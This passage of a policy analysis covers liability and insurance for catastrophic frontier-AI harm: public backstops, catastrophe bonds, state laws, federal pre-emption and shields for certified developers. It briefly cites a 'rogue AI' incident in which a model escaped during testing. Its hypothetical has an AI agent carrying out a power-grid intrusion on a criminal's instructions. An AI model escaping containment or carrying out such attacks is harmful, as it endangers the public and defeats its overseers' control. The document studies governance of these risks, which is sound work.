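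The law would also have to define the event that releases public money. CSIS suggests specifying the kind of model failure, the minimum total loss and the official who certifies the event. It cites the drug company Merck's dispute with its insurers over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a 2017 cyberattack. The dispute involved about $1.4 billion and was not settled until 2024. A narrow definition of "model failure" could exclude a blackout in which D's agent followed a criminal's instructions exactly.

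CSIS says the backstop would cost nothing if private insurance turned out to be sufficient. But it might still make developers less careful because they expect a rescue, which economists call charity hazard. If D's managers saw a 50% chance that the government would pay the victims and leave shareholders' $100 billion untouched, event B would cost D only $50 million a year in expectation. Refusing to legislate would not remove this hazard, because no government can credibly promise to abandon the victims of a trillion-dollar disaster. An explicit backstop at least lets the government charge for its help and attach safety conditions to it.

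### Event B, layer by layer

Now suppose that D has a $500 million catastrophe bond and that Congress has adopted Friedman's proposal. Suppose also that a statute makes the entire trillion dollars of damage recoverable and that nobody else has a claim on the developers' assets. D's $100 billion already includes its $10 billion escrow account.

These layers would pay $500.5 billion if every company kept its full value. That is unlikely, because the disaster would also damage the market for AI. The last two columns show what the layers would pay if each developer held $40 billion in cash and Treasury bills and $60 billion in shares of other AI companies, and those shares fell by 50% or 80%.

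| Payer, in billions of dollars | No fall | 50% fall | 80% fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bond investors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D, including its escrow account | 100 | 70 | 52 |
| Four similar developers | 400 | 280 | 208 |
| Left for the government or the victims | 499.5 | 649.5 | 739.5 |

With an 80% fall, the developers and the bond would together pay about a quarter of the damage. The bond and the escrow account would keep their value because they hold safe assets, but they are small. Shared liability might itself deepen the fall, because investors would know within hours that the four other developers could owe everything they had, and would refuse to lend to them or buy their shares.

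A mutual of these five companies would face the same difficulty if it planned to collect from its members after an accident, so it would need to hold much of its money in Treasury bills beforehand. Even then, it would have to raise five times D's total assets to cover the $499.5 billion shortfall.

Paying that shortfall would cost the government roughly $1,500 for every person in the United States, probably while its tax revenue was falling. Unlike the developers, it could borrow the money and spread the cost over decades. This is the main advantage of a public backstop over any private layer, although much of the cost would fall on people who never chose the risk.

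### Harm that money cannot repair

Even when there is enough money, compensation can't undo every loss. It can rebuild a power station and support a dead worker's family, but it can't bring the worker back. If an AI system killed everyone, there would be nobody to pay or receive damages. Trout points out that governments, too, are judgment-proof against such a disaster. Trout and colleagues agree that no institution can insure against the risk of extinction, but they think covering related, smaller risks may help control that risk.

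Charges that developers pay beforehand can still work, and near-miss damages might too if there were warnings. Trout's fee would become a tax on danger, with no promise of compensation. But its size would depend on the same unmeasurable probability as near-miss damages, so the choice of estimate would effectively decide whether D could operate at all. At the one-in-a-million chance of extinction considered earlier, the fee would be $80 billion a year, which D could pay only once. At one in a hundred million, it would be $800 million a year, and D could carry on for decades.

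A government might do better to make that decision openly. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) concludes that frontier AI urgently needs regulation that applies before harm occurs, with officials or neutral experts empowered to investigate and reduce the risks. They could stop D from training or releasing a model until it met specific safety conditions, without first putting a price on human survival.

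## Enacting the rules: statutes, pre-emption and liability shields

Officials can stop D from training a dangerous model only if a legislature has given them that power. Most of the financial rules need legislation too, although judges could adopt some of the liability rules without it.

| Measure | Could a court adopt it without a statute? |
| --- | --- |
| Strict liability for frontier development | Yes, by classifying the activity as abnormally dangerous |
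| Punitive damages for near misses, without recklessness | Only in states where judges created the recklessness requirement |
| Escrow, insurance or a catastrophe bond before release | No |
| A pool that charges rivals for D's accident | No |
| A cap on liability | No |
| Priority for victims in bankruptcy | No, and a state legislature can't grant it either |

California's judges could not drop the requirement of malice, oppression or fraud, because it is in the state's Civil Code. Judges also decide disputes between particular parties, so they can't order every developer to deposit money before anyone has suffered harm. The closest thing they can order is an abatement fund. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court largely upheld an order requiring three companies to pay into a fund for removing lead paint from homes. California's lawsuit against OpenAI also seeks abatement,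 so it could in principle end in a similar order. But that order would bind only OpenAI, and the money would go toward removing the danger, not compensating victims.

### State laws in December 2026

The best-known state laws on frontier AI focus on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million penalty is only 3% of the expected annual cost of event A, and it would go to the state, not to the victims.

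The disclosures could still help claimants. If D published a promise to test its agents against power-grid software and then skipped the tests, a jury in a negligence case would have simple evidence of carelessness. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI wants Congress to copy both laws and Illinois's SB 315 into a national framework.

In 2025, California legislators introduced AB 1405, which proposed a state register of AI auditors, and SB 813, which proposed that private organizations designated by the state should certify developers. An early version of SB 813 would have protected certified developers in lawsuits over injury and property damage. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes bills in Illinois, New York and other states that would apply product liability to AI, and others that would protect companies that follow recognized risk-management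 practices.

The Future of Life Institute published the ARCH Act in July, after most state legislatures had finished their regular sessions, so many of them can first consider it in January 2027, under new leaders. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won full control of six more states in November, as well as attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas.

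### How Washington could override the states

Federal law pre-empts, or displaces, conflicting state law. Congress can write an express pre-emption clause, or a court can find that a federal scheme leaves no room for a state rule.

The wording of an express pre-emption clause can decide whether victims may sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked a patient's lawsuit over a burst catheter because Congress had barred states from adding "requirements" for approved medical devices, and damages counted as a requirement. But in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Court let a widower sue over a boat engine without a propeller guard because the federal boating statute displaced only a state "law or regulation". Federal safety rules don't automatically rule out near-miss damages. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Court held that federal control of nuclear safety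 did not prevent a jury from awarding punitive damages for plutonium contamination.

The executive branch has tried to restrain the states without a new statute. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue over state AI laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be invalid where it conflicted with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, answered that the commission has no power to pre-empt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right that an executive order can't repeal a state statute, and an agency can displace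 one only with authority from Congress.

States have nevertheless retreated before any court has settled the question. In May, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law while xAI and the Justice Department were challenging the original. A Republican's bill on frontier safety failed in Utah's senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A legislature considering the ARCH Act is likely to face similar pressure.

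The main bill in Congress on catastrophic AI risk is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It would not pre-empt generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers, so claimants could still sue developers for ordinary negligence.

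The ARCH Act targets AI developers, so that exception would not protect it. The Act would probably survive anyway, because making D pay for a blackout is different from making D disclose, audit or report anything. The measures that would support the Act are more vulnerable to pre-emption. A state could not safely require an independent safety rating before D sold a catastrophe bond, since the bill reserves outside assessments for federal law. D might even challenge a state escrow requirement, because the clause on audits extends to approvals that a developer must obtain before releasing a model. The state would reply that a deposit pays for harm and does not assess safety.

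Trahan is rewriting the bill. In November her office proposed "floor preemption", which would leave in place state laws that offer more protection, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a *Politico* report that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes. An earlier draft of Trahan and Obernolte's wider AI package would have pre-empted state rules on model development for three years, and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against it.

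OpenAI's framework would replace state laws with federal evaluations whose methods don't exist yet. Khan warns that if Congress pre-empted the states before those methods were developed, developers could spend years under neither system.

Unpassed bills expire when the new Congress meets in January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. They would still need 60 senators to end a filibuster and two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto by President Trump, who has repeatedly rejected more AI regulation. Any federal liability law will therefore need Republican support.

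### Federal bills on who can sue

Some of that support exists. At a Senate hearing on 30 September about the attack on Hugging Face, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, argued that AI developers should face the same product liability as other manufacturers (Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*).

The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with the Democrat Dick Durbin in 2025, would write that principle into federal law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* lists claims for defective design and failure to warn, among others. Companies that use an AI system could ask a court to dismiss them from a case if the system's developer was available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). After event A, the victims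 would therefore sue D. After event B, D would be insolvent, so an electricity company that had used D's model carelessly would remain a defendant. This rule sensibly keeps another payer available.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026, the Trump America AI Act, would allow negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers. It covers financial harm as well as injury and property damage, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). Covering financial harm could matter more to the victims of event A than the choice between negligence and strict liability, because the usual rule excludes their $8 billion of lost business.

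Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy proposed a narrower law in October. Under their AI Agent Accountability Act, a developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to adopt reasonable safeguards (MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). The blackout's victims would still have to show that D was careless. The bill builds on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, whose definition of loss includes revenue lost to an interruption of service. A closed restaurant could try to use that definition, but a court might limit it to the owner of the hacked computers.

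On 7 October, Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which covers harm caused by AI agents. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). People who lose power because a stranger misused D's agent are such third parties.

The companies' positions are harder to classify than the senators'. OpenAI backs the Illinois bill that would limit liability for critical harms, but in its June blueprint it also accepts liability for severe harms with no blanket safe harbor, according to Khan. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI wants protection only for developers that meet certain conditions. Khan notes that OpenAI does not explain in the blueprint how this liability would work. Anthropic has put more emphasis on government testing, with officials able to block or reverse a deployment that fails the tests.

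The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, wants consistent national rules and opposed a broad AI law in Connecticut. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, said at a December debate that the organization wants Congress to match the strongest state protections (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for AI liability rules.

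Hawley supports liability, but he rejects an antitrust exemption that would let AI companies work together. Friedman's plan for shared liability includes such an exemption.

### The case for protecting certified developers

The most developed argument for a shield comes from Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later advised the White House, proposes that developers earn protection from some lawsuits by submitting to private oversight. *Liability for Misuse of Models*, an essay on the proposal, sets out the procedure:

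1. A legislature authorizes a government commission to license private certifiers that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry.
2. A developer may choose a certifier and agree to meet its safety and security standards. The certifier audits the developer every year.
3. While certified, the developer owes no tort damages for harm that results from other people's misuse of its models.
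4. The commission regularly audits the certifiers and decides whether to renew their licenses.
5. A certifier can withdraw protection from a developer that breaks its standards. If the commission revokes a negligent certifier's license, all of that certifier's clients lose their protection.

The shield would not cover recklessness, deceit or gross negligence. It would also leave a developer liable when its own model escaped during testing, so it would not have protected OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face.

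Ball objects to tort law mainly because it is unpredictable. Most cases end in dismissal or settlement, so courts rarely explain what developers must do. Juries also award very different sums for similar injuries. In the 1980s, after courts had expanded product liability, makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment struggled to buy insurance at any price. Ball fears similar uncertainty for AI, and thinks competing private certifiers could update their standards faster than a government agency.

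He also points out that only about half of the money paid in tort cases reaches the victims. The federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which handles most vaccine claims outside the ordinary courts, delivers about 85%. This is a good argument for replacing lawsuits with something cheaper. However, Ball's procedure includes legal protection like the vaccine makers' but omits the fund Congress paired with it, which pays injured people and is financed by a tax on every dose.

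Ball compares AI developers to telephone companies, which don't owe damages when a customer uses a phone to commit fraud. The comparison fits a chatbot that answers a criminal's question better than it fits an agent. A telephone company doesn't make the fraudulent calls, but D's agent carried out the grid intrusion itself.

A certified D would owe nothing for that blackout, because a user ordered it. If all of event A's risk came from misuse, D's expected cost would fall from $100 million a year to zero, and a precaution that halved the risk would save D nothing. Safety would then depend on whether the certifier required the precaution.

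The certifier might not inspect D strictly. Suppose it could earn an extra $5 million a year by going easy on D, which would raise the annual chance of event A from 1% to 2%. If event A would cost the certifier its license, and with it $100 million in future profits, the extra risk would cost it only $1 million a year on average. Its inspections could become a formality, and the victims would be left to sue a hacker with no money.

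*Liability for Misuse of Models* therefore proposes that certifiers put up their own capital, which could also compensate victims. If the certifier stood to lose $1 billion as well as its license, being lax would add $11 million a year to its expected costs, so it would do better to stay strict. Holding the capital idle would cost about $80 million a year at the 8% rate used earlier, and D would probably pay most of this through higher fees. D might accept the higher fees because the shield saves it $100 million. But the victims of event A would still receive only a tenth of their losses.

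Ball suggests a simpler, optional safeguard in which the shield could stop at $500 million of property damage or at some number of deaths. Above that threshold, developers would lose the protection or keep only a presumption that they had taken reasonable care. The essay's proposal would make the threshold compulsory and far lower, at two or three times the $23.8 million median of jury awards above $10 million, and would require insurance.

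Either amount would put event A outside the shield, and D would regain its full incentive if protection ended completely at the threshold. The shield would then cover only smaller claims, where a certificate could spare a careful developer many unpredictable lawsuits. A shield without such a limit removes the main financial reason to prevent catastrophic harm.

The FRONTIER Act would create licensed verifiers similar to Ball's certifiers but would protect them from lawsuits. Victims could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. In event A, the closed businesses and the owners of damaged property could not sue the verifier at all. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this model and where Ball was a fellow, praised the bill for making verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes, but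 they would be accountable mainly through the risk of losing their licenses.

A practical reason for immunity is that few firms would agree to check D's models if one mistake could expose them to a $10 billion claim. Requiring the verifier to post a limited bond would address that fear and still give it something to lose.

The bill's standard for verifiers is also lenient. They would check whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If D's model brought society $5 billion a year and created the $1 billion annual risk of event B, it could pass without the $200 million precaution, even though the precaution would save society $500 million a year.

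A narrower federal shield, Senator Cynthia Lummis's *RISE Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would protect developers when a doctor, lawyer or other professional makes an error while using their AI for a client. According to CongressDocket, a developer would lose this protection if it acted recklessly, or if it failed to update its documentation within 30 days of discovering a new kind of failure and harm resulted. This is easier to defend than a general shield, because an injured patient could still sue the doctor, who usually has malpractice insurance. The bill would not help D after the blackout.

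### Laws that arrive after the disaster

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990 because of the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska. The act applied only to spills that happened after it became law, so people harmed by the *Exxon Valdez* spill had to rely on older law.

A statute passed after event A could easily have the same limit. Under *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), federal courts presume that a new law does not attach new consequences to past conduct unless Congress clearly says so, and state courts generally follow a similar presumption. A legislature could write a law that reached back to event A, and the Supreme Court has sometimes allowed this for compensation. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining* (1976), the Court let Congress charge coal companies for black lung disease in miners who had already left the industry. But in *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), it protected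 a company from paying for retired miners' health care decades after the company had stopped mining coal. Retroactive punitive damages would be even harder to defend, and the Court warned in *Landgraf* that they would raise a serious constitutional question.

Judges have more freedom than legislators to apply a new liability rule retroactively. A court that adopted strict liability in the lawsuit over event A would normally apply it to that lawsuit. That prospect gives D only a small incentive now. If D takes reasonable care and puts the chance of such a ruling at one in five, its expected cost for event A is $20 million a year, compared with $100 million under a statute already in force.

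Even a valid retroactive claim might go unpaid, because a law passed after the disaster could not put money into an escrow account that D never had to open, or arrange catastrophe bond cover after the event.

A state should also specify in the statute whether it covers harm from models that are already public. Suppose a state enacts the ARCH Act in 2027, and in 2028 someone uses weights that D released in 2026 to black out a grid. D would argue that the law penalizes a release that was lawful at the time. The victims would answer that they were harmed after the law was enacted. The state has a good reason to cover the harm if D can still reduce it, for example by helping grid operators defend against the model.
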